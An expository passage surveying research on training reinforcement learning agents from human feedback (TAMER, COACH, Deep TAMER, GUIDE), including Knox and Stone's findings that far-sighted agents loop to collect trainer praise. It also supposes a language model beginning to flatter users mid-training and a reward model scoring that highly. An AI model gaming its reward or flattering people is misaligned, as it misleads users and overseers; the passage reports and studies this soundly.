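The 2008 version needed enough time between actions for the trainer to respond to each one. That works in Tetris, where the agent places less than one piece per second. In Mountain Car, the task of rocking a car out of a valley, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, and the trainer can't react before the next action.

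In 2009, Knox and Stone dealt with this by assuming that each signal concerns one action and estimating which one. They choose a probability distribution f(x) for the delay x between an action and the trainer's signal. If a time step began t seconds before the signal and ended t′ seconds before it, its credit is the probability that the delay lies between the two:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t′ to x = t

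For example, suppose the agent acts every 0.2 seconds, the trainer's delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and the signal arrives just as a step ends. The latest step gets no credit, because the delay is at least 0.2 seconds. Each of the three steps before it gets a third of the credit, and older steps get none. If the signal arrives halfway through a step instead, the four steps before that one get a sixth, a third, a third and a sixth.

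Real reaction times are less evenly spread, with a peak and a long tail. Knox and Stone illustrate this with a gamma(2.0, 0.28) distribution. If 0.28 is its scale in seconds and the curve starts at 0.2 seconds, the most likely delay is 0.48 seconds. With time steps of 0.2 seconds, the latest step gets no credit, the four before it get 16%, 26%, 21% and 15%, from newest to oldest, and the remaining 22% goes to older steps.

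The agent multiplies each step's features by that step's credit, adds the results and updates the model once with the sum. An ordinary eligibility trace would give the most credit to the latest action, which the trainer can't have judged yet.

Knox and Stone assume that a signal concerns a single action, but acknowledge that this will sometimes be wrong. They expect little harm because credit is spread over recent steps anyway.

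### The first experiments

Nine people, four of them with no background in computer science, trained Tetris agents. None of them knew how the agent learned or which features it used. After two practice runs, their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The comparison figures in the table come mostly from other researchers' papers.

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games to reach peak |
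|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The table understates TAMER's advantage in speed, because a game with thousands of cleared lines lasts far longer than one with 66. Policy iteration also had a head start from hand-written weights that already cleared about 30 lines per game. But the best methods eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines as TAMER.

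Knox and Stone later connected such plateaus with the flaws in human reinforcement. The Tetris results are weak evidence for this, because the agent's model was also limited. In 2008, Knox and Stone suspected that the plateau came from the constant step size and a linear model that couldn't express the trainer's judgements well enough. For a public demonstration, they increased the number of features from 21 to 46 (*Interactive Shaping of a Tetris Agent Using the TAMER Framework*, Knox and Stone, 2009). They informally estimated that a good trainer could then get the agent to clear five to ten times as many lines. That improvement came from a better model, with the same kind of signal. The trainers' low standards may still have contributed to the plateau, since most of the original trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think the agent could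 improve.

In Mountain Car, 19 people each trained a TAMER agent for three runs of twenty episodes, with the first run as practice. On average, these agents did better in the first five episodes than the best-tuned version of Sarsa(λ), a form of temporal-difference learning with eligibility traces, and about equally well after that. Over all twenty episodes, the TAMER agents took less total time to reach the goal. According to Knox and Stone's 2010 paper, many autonomous agents overtake TAMER with more training.

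Agents trained by the best five people consistently beat Sarsa(λ), and those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than its best-tuned version. Some of the gap between the two groups is probably luck, because Knox and Stone picked the groups by their agents' results. Sarsa(λ) had an advantage in the comparison, because they had tuned it over at least fifty rounds of testing that its learning curve doesn't include.

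### Judging a game without being good at it

A trainer can foresee the effects of an action only in a task they understand. A beginner watching a chess opening may have no idea whether a quiet pawn move is good, so any signal they gave would be a guess. Knox and Stone left open how TAMER should handle tasks in which part of the behaviour is hidden or its results come late.

But judging an action can be much easier than choosing one. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) tested this with the Atari game Bowling. It replaced TAMER's linear model with a neural network so the agent could learn directly from the screen. A separate network, trained beforehand without human signals, compressed the 51,200 pixel values of two successive screens into 100 numbers. The agent also stored every signal and learned from it repeatedly.

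Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. All nine agents learned to play at least as well as their trainers, and six played better. Two standard deep reinforcement learning methods learned nothing useful in 15 minutes, and in earlier research they had still failed after at least 50 million steps. Five people who used the original TAMER on the same screens also failed, probably because a linear model can't extract useful features from pixels.

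The trainers had played only two games each, so beating them was not very hard, but after 15 minutes the agents' average score also passed a professional game tester's. Bowling is particularly easy for people to judge because the ball reaches the pins within seconds and anyone can see whether it hit them. The experiment shows that a trainer doesn't need to be good at the game, but it doesn't test whether people can judge actions whose effects take an hour to appear.

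### How short the delay is

Warnell and colleagues assumed that a trainer's signal comes 0.2 to 4 seconds after the behaviour it refers to. At the game's 20 frames per second, each signal applies to 76 frames, with a weight of about 1.3% on each, so it labels a few seconds of behaviour rather than a single action. The trainers gave roughly one signal for every 25 frames.

Other researchers have chosen quite different delays. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) found that a delay of just over one second worked for agents trained in Minecraft, while an earlier robot experiment had used 0.2 seconds. The exact choice may not matter much. In *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026), windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds gave success rates of 69%, 71% and 76% on one task. The standard deviations were about 45 percentage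 points over five runs, so these differences could easily be chance.

Brain signals could shorten the delay further. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes a signal that scalp electrodes can detect when a person notices an error. It has a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and a positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. Using this signal would save the time it takes to press a key, but people would still need time to understand what they had seen. Separating the signal from other brain activity is also difficult.

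Even a four-second delay is trivial compared with waiting for the end of a chess game. Knox and Stone's premise about speed holds up well for any task where the trainer can recognise a mistake as it happens.

### The same step can earn praise or blame

TAMER treats a trainer's signal as a label that depends only on the state and the action. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with online participants who trained a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

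The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two episodes, some participants saw it walk straight across the green squares, some saw it take the shortest route that avoided them, and some saw it take a longer route that also avoided them. In the third and last episode, every participant saw that longer route. The table shows how they rated its first step.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same step |
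|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | +9.8 |
| Took the same safe but longer route | −18.3 |
| Took the shortest safe route | −10.8 |

Participants who had seen the dog misbehave treated the step as an improvement, while the others treated it as a disappointment, so no fixed function H(s, a) can produce both reactions.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human reinforcement resembles the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 1 and 2. If the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +1 and deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always takes the best action, the middle one's advantage falls to about −1. The best action's advantage is then close to 0, so a trainer has little reason to keep praising it.

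Trainers often give less praise over time. In the Tetris experiment, the amount of feedback fell sharply after the third game, although the games stayed about as long. Tiredness could also explain this drop, so MacGlashan and colleagues compared ratings of a single step.

Their own method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the signal f in place of the advantage in a policy-gradient update:

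θ ← θ + α · f · ∇log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters. Praise always makes the action more likely, and blame makes it less likely. If the trainer's signals equal the advantage on average, the method converges to a policy that no small adjustment improves. However, people can't see the agent's policy and have to estimate it from its behaviour.

In TAMER, by contrast, weak praise can discourage an action. Suppose earlier training has left Ĥ at 8 for standing still and 5 for moving forward. If the agent stands still and the trainer gives a single +1, the error is −7. With α = 0.5, the prediction for standing still falls to 4.5, so the agent moves forward next time. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a small wheeled robot. They rewarded it heavily for staying put when it saw a ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both were present,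 the robot correctly stayed, but one mild reward for staying made it drive off.

The same robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, and three with TAMER. The only trainer in the comparison was one of the researchers, who deliberately used the training techniques that COACH supports. The comparison shows that the fault in TAMER is real, but not how often it would affect ordinary trainers.

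One of those techniques also brings back some of the credit assignment that a trainer was supposed to remove. To teach the robot to approach the cylinder, the trainer led it there with the ball and then gave a special reward of +4 for the whole sequence. The trace for an ordinary signal lost half its strength in about 0.45 seconds, but the trace for this reward took nearly four minutes, so the agent had to spread the reward over thousands of earlier actions.

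*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes the recognition that human feedback is not an MDP reward as the central theoretical contribution of this research. Researchers still disagree about what the feedback is. TAMER treats it as the value of an action, COACH as a comparison with current behaviour, and a 2013 method called Advise as evidence about which action is right. I think this disagreement makes it harder to say when feedback is "flawed". A participant who praised the dog for no longer crossing the green squares made no mistake, but an agent that took the praise as a fixed label would learn the wrong lesson from it.

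### Larger groups of trainers

Most of the early studies had fewer than ten trainers, who were often the researchers themselves. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 adults for *GUIDE*, none of whom had training in the tasks or the algorithms. Instead of pressing keys, participants moved a mouse pointer over a scale from bad to good, which gave the agent a signal at every step. The delay between the agent's behaviour and the trainer's response could then be treated as a single constant. Human reinforcement delivered this way is no longer sparse, but a pointer left in place while the trainer looks away still counts as a judgement, whereas TAMER would have ignored a period without feedback.

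After ten minutes of human feedback, agents had success rates up to 30% higher than agents trained by the same method without it. The agents given feedback also received the games' own rewards, so the result applies to the two signals together. In another 2024 study, *CREW*, 50 people took tests of cognitive ability and then trained agents with a version of Deep TAMER. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) examines whether a robot's appearance affects how generously people rate it.

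Trainers also differed a great deal in the larger studies. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, report that people who scored higher on some of the cognitive tests trained much better agents in the GUIDE study. They also found that the same person often gave very different ratings to behaviour that looked similar. They attribute this to people rewarding exploration early on and later expecting the agent to head for the goal. Their plots show the inconsistency but not when the trainer gave each rating, so readers can't use them to tell rising standards from ordinary noise.

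Ji and Chen's remedy is to compare only ratings that the trainer gave close together. They form 45 pairs from ten consecutive ratings, which cover about five seconds. The higher-rated behaviour in each pair counts as preferred, unless the ratings differ by less than 5% of the range, which counts as a tie. If the trainer's standards rise slowly, both ratings in a pair fall by about the same amount, so the preference stays the same. They also combine the judgements of different trainers to reduce individual errors. In the more complex tasks, agents trained on the combined judgements did better than those trained on a detailed reward written by experts.

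### When people compare whole answers

Developers of language models also train them on human judgements, but usually not by having someone react while the model writes. A person reads two complete answers to the same question and chooses the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score r that fits these choices. In the formula that Ji and Chen use, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

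P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model using the scores of its new answers.

These preference labels come from people, but they lack the properties that Knox and Stone's argument depends on. Suppose answer A explains a medical condition clearly but gives the wrong dose in its third sentence, while answer B is vague but correct. A preference for B doesn't identify the sentence that decided it. If each answer is 500 tokens long, the label carries at most 1 bit about 1,000 tokens. A trainer watching the model write could have disapproved of the third sentence as it appeared.

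The label also comes late, after the whole answer is finished, and developers often collect labels before they start the reinforcement learning. When the reward model then scores a new answer, it gives one number at the end, which leaves the same credit assignment problem as a right-or-wrong verdict.

People need less foresight when they compare finished answers, because they can see where each line of reasoning ended up instead of guessing from its opening. Comparisons also avoid the problem of a rating scale that shifts over time. A reward model gives graded scores, so two wrong answers can get different rewards, whereas a right-or-wrong checker would give both 0.

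An agent needs much more experience to learn from preferences. Warnell and colleagues contrast Deep TAMER with a 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared clips of an agent's behaviour. That method needed about 10 million simulator steps while people gave their judgements, compared with a few thousand for Deep TAMER. Needing more experience is less of a disadvantage for a language model than for a robot, because a language model can produce millions of answers without wearing out any hardware.

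A live trainer can also respond to new behaviour. If a model starts to flatter its users halfway through training, the trainer can disapprove the first time it happens. Preference labels collected earlier may include no examples of flattery, and the reward model might score it highly until someone collects new labels.

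## Learning from human signals, alone and with the coded reward

A TAMER agent takes the action for which it predicts the most approval and ignores any approval that might come later. These predictions could instead serve as the reward function of an MDP. The agent would then add them up over future steps with γ near 1, as it would with a coded reward (one that a designer has written into the program).

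With γ = 0, an agent can learn which action its trainer wants in each state, but not the goal those actions serve, so the trainer has to micromanage it. A far-sighted agent could learn from a trainer who rewarded it only for reaching the goal. It might find a better route than the one the trainer knew, and if something blocked that route, it could plan another.

Knox and Stone noted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) that earlier researchers had mostly avoided far-sighted learning from human reward. With coded rewards, the discount factor γ is rarely below 0.9. Six earlier projects that used human reward had values from 0.7 to 0.99, and TAMER used 0. Even the project with γ = 0.99 was short-sighted, because its time steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was discounted over 200 steps to 0.134 of its value.

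### Praise that adds up

People tend to praise agents more than they punish them. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) checked the records of 27 people who trained Tetris agents and 19 who trained Mountain Car agents. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents cleared fewer than ten lines a game, but their trainers still gave them more positive than negative reward. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave mostly positive signals during the first quarter of training, when agents generally perform worst.

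This generosity does little harm at γ = 0, because the agent only compares the actions available in its current state. When γ is near 1, the praise adds up. Suppose a trainer gives +1 whenever the agent steps towards the goal and nothing when it steps back. An agent that shuttles between two cells then earns 0.5 per step on average. At γ = 0.99, continuing forever is worth about

0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50

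If the episode ends at the goal, the agent receives no reward afterwards. The reward for arriving would have to be about 50 to match the shuttle's return, so a trainer whose key gives a reward of 1 would have to press it about fifty times for that single step. At γ = 0.9, about five presses would be enough. At γ = 1, no finite number of presses would be enough, because the shuttle's return is infinite.

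Knox and Stone call a loop with positive total reward a positive circuit. The corridor had one when its designer added a bonus for every step forward. With human feedback, a positive circuit can come from the way people naturally praise and blame, even if nobody writes it into the reward function. To avoid positive circuits at γ = 1, a trainer would have to give at least as much blame as praise around every possible loop. Potential-based shaping balances its rewards in a similar way automatically, but a person pressing keys has no such formula.

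### Tests with episodic tasks

Knox and Stone first tested this with the 19 Mountain Car trainers' records. They fitted a model to each trainer's signals and used it as the only reward for a version of Sarsa(λ) that looked up to three steps ahead. For each model, they ran 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors, and stopped an episode after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the hilltop.

At γ = 1, performance was the worst possible with all 19 models, as the car never reached the goal in the last 500 episodes. The same happened with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. The agents had learned to collect approval, since the predicted reward per episode was higher at γ = 1 than at γ = 0 with every model. At γ = 1, they often drove well at first but got worse as they learned. The researchers watched five of these agents, and all five went round in circuits.

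This test is weak because the trainers had originally worked with myopic agents. They might have given a far-sighted agent less praise after seeing how it reacted. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people trained agents live at the γ being tested.

The researchers recruited 50 people online, ten for each of five discount factors (γ). Each person taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest path took 19 moves. The robot moved about every 0.8 seconds, and the trainer had one key worth +1 and another worth −1. Training ended after the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves. They excluded incomplete or unusable sessions, which left 10 people at γ = 0, 8 at 0.7, 10 at 0.9, 7 at 0.99 and 7 at 1.

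The robot used VI-TAMER, which learns a model of the trainer's signals as TAMER does but chooses actions by value iteration. It ran about 40 passes of value iteration over the maze between moves, so it always acted almost optimally under its current model. Differences between the groups therefore came from the choice of γ, not from poor planning.

Success fell as γ rose. The share of agents that reached the goal all five times was significantly lower at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) and γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) than at γ = 0, but not at γ = 0.7 (p = 0.44). In every group, the agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to blame than all the agents that did.

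After training, 35 of the 42 models (83.3%) contained at least one positive circuit. This count matches the article's breakdown by group, which lists seven models without a circuit, but the article's preview of its results gives 86.6%. Knox and Stone had earlier given 66.7% in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*.

Trainers adapted to far-sighted agents. Everyone at γ = 0 gave more praise than blame, but most trainers at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 did the opposite. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. But half of the trainers who gave mostly negative reward still created a positive circuit. Those who avoided one gave at least about 1.6 times as much blame as praise.

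A trainer could give only punishment, so that the agent learns to reach the goal quickly to end the punishment. This works only if there is no other way to end the episode. If a maze has a pit that also ends the episode and is closer than the goal, constant punishment could teach the agent to jump into the pit.

The groups had between seven and ten people and worked with one small maze, so the success rates are imprecise. Knox and Stone also warn that a different task, interface, set of instructions or value for each key might give qualitatively different results. The two experiments still support each other, because the first tested the same models at many discount factors and the second let people adjust to the agent they were training.

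### Sending the agent back to the start

If reward stops at the goal, an agent with a generous trainer loses further reward by reaching it. Knox and Stone removed this problem by sending the agent from the goal back to the start without ending the episode. The task then continues indefinitely, and the agent has another chance to earn praise each time it reaches the goal.

Suppose a trainer gives 0.5 for each of the first 18 moves along the shortest path, 1.5 for the last move and nothing for stepping back. At γ = 0.99, walking to the goal once gives a discounted return of 9.5, while moving back and forth between two cells on the path forever gives 25.1. If the agent goes back to the start after each arrival, walking the path repeatedly gives 54.8, so the best policy reaches the goal even though the trainer's signals are the same.

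In a continuing task, equal praise at every step is like adding a constant to every reward, so it does not harm an agent that can find the best policy. Uneven praise can still cause problems. If the trainer gave a reward of 1 for every step in one corner of the maze, staying there would be worth 100 and the agent would never leave.

Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with this change. They recruited 25 people for each discount factor, and 20 to 23 remained in each group. Success rates were now similar at all four values of γ below 1, and the rate of five arrivals was highest at γ = 0.99. No pairwise difference was significant, though the one between γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 came close (p = 0.057). Undiscounted return (γ = 1) is usually unsuitable for a continuing task anyway.

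A higher ratio of praise to blame was also no longer associated with failure. At γ = 0, 0.7 and 0.9, agents that received a higher ratio tended to be more successful. Knox and Stone describe the results at γ = 0.99 as the first successful far-sighted learning from human reward.

The groups at γ = 0 give some idea of how much chance could affect these comparisons. The episodic and continuing versions are the same task for a fully myopic agent. The two groups still had different success rates, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.29). The second experiment also took place at another time, so it may have drawn on a different population.

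### What far-sighted agents learned

Agents with similar success rates can still have learned different things. Knox and Stone took the agents that had reached the goal five times within 300 moves and started them in each of ten cells away from the shortest path. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the goal within 100 moves from all ten cells. Agents trained with lower discount factors were generally less reliable. The discount factor may have affected how often agents visited these cells during training, which could explain part of the difference.

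In another test, the researchers blocked the shortest path two cells before the goal. The agents received no further training, so they had to find another route using what they had already learned.

| Discount factor | Agents that still reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | None |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

A myopic agent learns which moves its trainer approved of, but this helps little when it can't make those moves. Some of the agents at γ = 0.99 must have learned that reaching the goal was valuable in itself. The other ten failed with the same γ, perhaps because their trainers had mainly rewarded them for following the route. If a trainer gives +1 for each correct step and −1 for each wrong one, the signals describe a policy, whatever γ the agent uses.

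### When planning reaches only nearby states

VI-TAMER can update its estimates for all 30 cells of the maze many times between moves, but it couldn't do this for every state in a task as large as backgammon. In large tasks, most practical algorithms concentrate their updates on states near the agent's current one. To study the effect of this, Knox and Stone built a second version, aVI-TAMER, which updates its estimates along possible 40-step paths from the agent's current cell.

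On the continuing maze at γ = 0.99, agents took an average of 272 moves to first reach the goal with aVI-TAMER, compared with 93 with VI-TAMER. The difference was highly significant, based on 19 usable sessions for aVI-TAMER and 22 for VI-TAMER.

The likely cause is again praise. Every estimated value starts at 0. The agent wanders near the start, receives mostly positive signals and raises its estimates for those cells. Distant cells still have an estimate of 0 and look worse, so the agent stays near the start and updates the cells there even more. The trainer can't correct this by praising the last few steps before the goal, because the agent never gets there.

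In an ordinary task with sparse reward, optimistic starting values would encourage exploration. But when a person is training the agent, an agent that explores thoroughly will keep trying actions the trainer has already discouraged. It will appear not to be learning, and the trainer may get frustrated or give up. Knox and Stone suggest starting with a less optimistic estimate, such as the average reward, but they didn't test it.

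When updates were local, making the task continuing no longer clearly improved success, but it may have made good behaviour more stable. In the episodic version, 7 of the 9 agents that completed an early run by the shortest path later went back to slower routes, compared with 4 of 11 in the continuing version. With so few agents, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

A final maze experiment added a pit closer to the start than the goal. VI-TAMER on the continuing task did best on every measure, though not always significantly better than aVI-TAMER. On the episodic task, agents with limited planning were more likely to reach the goal ten times than those that planned over the whole maze (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was worse at finding positive circuits. As with other faulty rewards, an agent that optimises human reward less effectively can do the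 task better.

They recommend myopic learning for current applications, where local updates are probably unavoidable, and far-sighted learning on continuing tasks for research into more capable agents. An agent that has both a coded reward and a trainer can instead use the human signals only as advice about which actions to try.

### Eight ways to combine the signals

Human signals make learning fast, and a coded reward can keep improving the agent after those signals no longer help. In 2010, Knox and Stone tried to combine these advantages by first having a person train a TAMER agent. After the training ended, they kept the agent's model of the trainer, Ĥ, fixed while SARSA(λ) learned from the ordinary Mountain Car reward of −1 per step.

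They used models from two of the 19 Mountain Car trainers, one whose agent had performed near the middle and one whose agent had performed best. Each learning run lasted 500 episodes, and they made at least 30 runs for each combination. They judged a method by its average reward over all 500 episodes and over the last 100. A successful method had to beat both SARSA(λ) without human help and a TAMER agent that only followed Ĥ, on at least one of these measures.

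The table shows the results when the learner's action values started at about −120. The SARSA(λ) results, included for comparison, are from its better starting value of 0.

| Method | How the agent uses Ĥ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds a fading multiple of Ĥ to the reward | Better than SARSA(λ) |
| 2 | Adds Ĥ to the features that describe an action | Consistently worse |
| 3 | Trains the initial Q to match a multiple of Ĥ | No consistent improvement |
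| 4 | Adds a fixed multiple of Ĥ to Q, including in updates | Better |
| 5 | Adds an extra action, "do what TAMER would do" | Better with one trainer, much worse with the other |
| 6 | Adds a fading multiple of Ĥ to Q only when choosing an action | Best overall |
| 7 | Takes TAMER's action with a fading probability | Second best over the whole run |
| 8 | Uses the highest Ĥ in each state as a shaping potential | Little effect |

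With the best trainer's model, only methods 6 and 7 earned more reward over the whole run than the TAMER agent. Besides speeding up learning, the successful methods led to better performance. After 900 episodes, SARSA(λ) alone still took about 99 to 103 steps per episode, depending on its starting values. Almost all the combinations that had beaten it by episode 500 were already taking fewer steps than that.

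These results somewhat favour the combinations, because Knox and Stone tried four to six settings for each method that had an adjustable parameter and reported the best one. However, they kept SARSA(λ)'s own settings at values they had tuned without human help, which may have disadvantaged methods that changed its inputs or starting estimates.

Method 8 has the guarantee of potential-based shaping but hardly helped. One possible reason is that people's signals contain information about which actions are better in a given state, but little about which states are good. The trainers may also have adjusted to TAMER, which wouldn't have used information about states anyway.

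### Why the advice works best outside the reward

In method 6, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w · Ĥ(s, a)

The weight w falls by 2% after every episode. The agent uses Ĥ only to make this choice, and still updates Q from the coded reward alone. Ĥ therefore guides what the agent tries, but the agent does not learn to accumulate the trainer's approval.

Suppose one action leads to the goal in 100 steps and another in 99, so their true values are −100 and −99. The trainer prefers the slower action, and Ĥ predicts 0.8 for it and −0.5 for the faster one. If w starts at 10, the totals are −92 for the slower action and −104 for the faster one, so the agent chooses the slower one. Once the agent has learned the true values, it still chooses the slower action as long as w is above about 0.77. After 127 episodes, w falls below that and the agent switches to the faster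 action.

If the weight on the human signal never faded, the agent would follow the trainer's mistake forever and might never adopt a policy that is optimal under R. Because the weight fades, the coded reward determines which policy is best in the long run, although the agent may still not learn that policy.

The same arrangement can help when a coded reward is sparse. Suppose Ĥ favours the correct action in nine of the corridor's ten cells but favours the exit in the fourth. An agent that always follows Ĥ never reaches the end. If it acts at random on one step in ten, it reaches the end about once in 32 episodes, compared with once in 1,024 for a completely random agent. The reward can then raise the agent's estimate for the correct action in the fourth cell, and the trainer's mistake matters less as w decreases.

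Knox and Stone expect human training to be most useful in tasks where an agent has to explore for a long time before it receives reward that distinguishes good behaviour from bad. They also expect it to help when the reward is noisy or when good but imperfect policies keep the agent from finding the best one. Their test task, Mountain Car, was much easier than many such tasks, since SARSA(λ) could solve it without help.

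Method 1 also fades out the influence of Ĥ, but it changes what Q estimates. It adds each prediction of approval to the return, so a loop with enough predicted approval can look valuable. In Method 4, the multiple of Ĥ never fades, but the agent uses the sum of Q and that multiple as its estimate of the return. If the agent stores a separate value for each state-action pair, its updates can eventually make Q cancel any error in Ĥ.

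SARSA(λ) alone did best when the values of Q started at 0, which is optimistic in Mountain Car because every real return is negative. Nearly all the combinations did better with starting values of about −120. Suppose the trainer's preferred action leads to the goal in 100 steps. If all values start at 0, trying that action lowers its value towards −100, so untried actions look better. If they start at −120, trying it raises its value above those of the untried actions, which agrees with the trainer's preference.

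Method 7 also leaves the reward unchanged, but at each step either the trainer's model or the learner has full control. The probability of following the model starts at 1 and falls by 2% per episode, so it reaches one half after 34 episodes. Method 6 allows a strong preference in Q to override a weak one in Ĥ, and it earned significantly more reward than method 7 over the whole run. By the last 100 episodes, there was little difference between the two.

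### Training while the agent learns from reward

Fading out the human influence on a fixed schedule works if the trainer finishes before the agent starts learning from the coded reward. But if the agent gets stuck at episode 60 and the trainer wants to step in, most of that influence has already gone. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, therefore made the weight of the human influence depend on when and where the trainer had recently given feedback.

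Their agent keeps a trace for each feature of its situation. A signal from the trainer raises the traces for the features present at that moment, and all traces fade between signals. The weight of Ĥ in a given state depends on the traces for the features present there, so feedback given while the car is on one slope has little influence when the car is in a very different position. Without new feedback, the weights fall to about a tenth of their size over 100 episodes.

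The researchers compared adding Ĥ to the reward (method 1) with using it only to choose actions (method 6). Each agent learned for 500 episodes. Two of the researchers acted as trainers, starting at the beginning, after 20 episodes or after 60, and stopping ten episodes later. Each trainer repeated every combination of method and starting time ten times, for a total of 120 sessions.

Using Ĥ to choose actions improved on SARSA(λ) at all three starting times. Adding Ĥ to the reward helped while the trainer was present, but performance fell sharply within 50 episodes after training ended and took about another 100 episodes to recover. Over the whole run, adding Ĥ to the reward did worse than SARSA(λ) alone, though the difference was not always significant.

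The delay before the collapse fits the idea that praise was adding up, because temporal-difference learning takes time to build up estimates of long-term approval. Knox and colleagues point out that the two methods are equivalent to using different discount factors for the human signal. Adding Ĥ to the reward gives it the same γ as the coded reward, which is 1 in Mountain Car. Adding Ĥ only when choosing actions gives it a γ of 0, so the agent can take account of long-term task reward while considering only the trainer's immediate approval.

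It can also benefit from a model that would sometimes fail on its own. In some sessions, an agent that only followed Ĥ would have looped forever from certain starting positions. The table compares those sessions with the others. Each cell gives the average reward per episode for training that began after 0, 20 and 60 episodes, in that order. A value of −98 means the car took an average of 98 steps to reach the goal.

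| Behaviour of the model alone | Ĥ added to the reward | Ĥ used only to choose actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal from every tested start | −138, −141, −131 | −98, −102, −104 |
| Loops forever from some starts | −137, −162, −135 | −99, −103, −103 |

When the agent used Ĥ only to choose actions, its averages with the two kinds of model were within one step of each other. The coded reward corrected the faults that would have trapped a TAMER agent. But both trainers were experts who had helped design the experiment, so the results show what good training can add rather than what an ordinary user would achieve.

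In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) tested the four successful methods from 2010 on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The coded reward was +1 for every step the pole stayed up. Methods 6 and 7 again beat SARSA(λ) and TAMER, over the whole run and at the end. Method 4 also beat them, but by smaller margins. Method 1 made no significant difference, even at its best setting.

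They also varied the strength of the human influence over a wide range. Methods 6 and 7 performed best in this comparison too, which is useful because a designer may not be able to test many settings first. Across both tasks, methods worked better the more directly they affected the choice of action, and worse the more they changed the updates to Q. The researchers then used methods 6 and 7 successfully in agents that learned from both signals at once, with a person free to step in at any time.

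People tend to give less feedback as training goes on, so a trainer who can step in at any time may not do so often. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for signals that would take less effort. They recorded the faces of 561 museum visitors, aged 6 to 72, as they used keys to train an agent in a version of the video game *Super Mario*. In a later simulation, an agent could learn from feedback that a neural network predicted from the trainers' expressions alone.

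The visitors' agents learned only from the keys, because interpreting faces accurately in real time was too difficult. Telling people that their expressions would count made those expressions easier to interpret, probably because people exaggerated them. Smiling on purpose still takes effort, so it's unclear how much work using expressions as feedback would save over a long training session.

### Corrections as another kind of signal

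A person can also show the agent what to do. Li and colleagues report that trainers in Thomaz and Breazeal's work could suggest actions as well as give rewards, and that the suggestions further improved the agent's performance. If a robot receives 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, a person might briefly take control, for example to steer its arm back towards a socket it was about to miss.

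This kind of correction can carry much more information than disapproval. Suppose the arm can move in eight directions, and each is equally likely to be the only right one. Disapproval of a wrong direction leaves seven possibilities and gives 0.19 bits of information. Moving the arm in the right direction identifies the answer and gives 3 bits.

A correction also changes what happens next. In the corridor, a wrong action ends the episode, so disapproval comes too late to change the outcome. If a person took over before each mistake, the agent would reach the reward in its first episode. It would then have a complete successful example and could continue learning from the coded reward.

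But to give corrections, a person has to know how to do the task and be able to control the robot. The trainers who taught agents to play Bowling only had to recognise a good throw. If a person can see that a robot is folding a shirt badly but can't operate its arms well enough to fold one, they can give useful evaluative signals but not useful corrections.

Of the eight methods, method 7 is the closest to a correction, since another policy, Ĥ, sometimes takes control and the agent learns from the results. But Ĥ takes control on a schedule, whereas a person usually intervenes because something is about to go wrong. Such interventions can mislead the agent about the value of its own actions. Suppose a robot often lets a plug drift away from its socket, and a person rescues nine out of ten such attempts. If the robot learns the value of whatever behaviour it observes, including the rescues,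 it will give drifting a value of about 0.9. But if it can't yet recover by itself, drifting has a value of 0 when the person isn't there.
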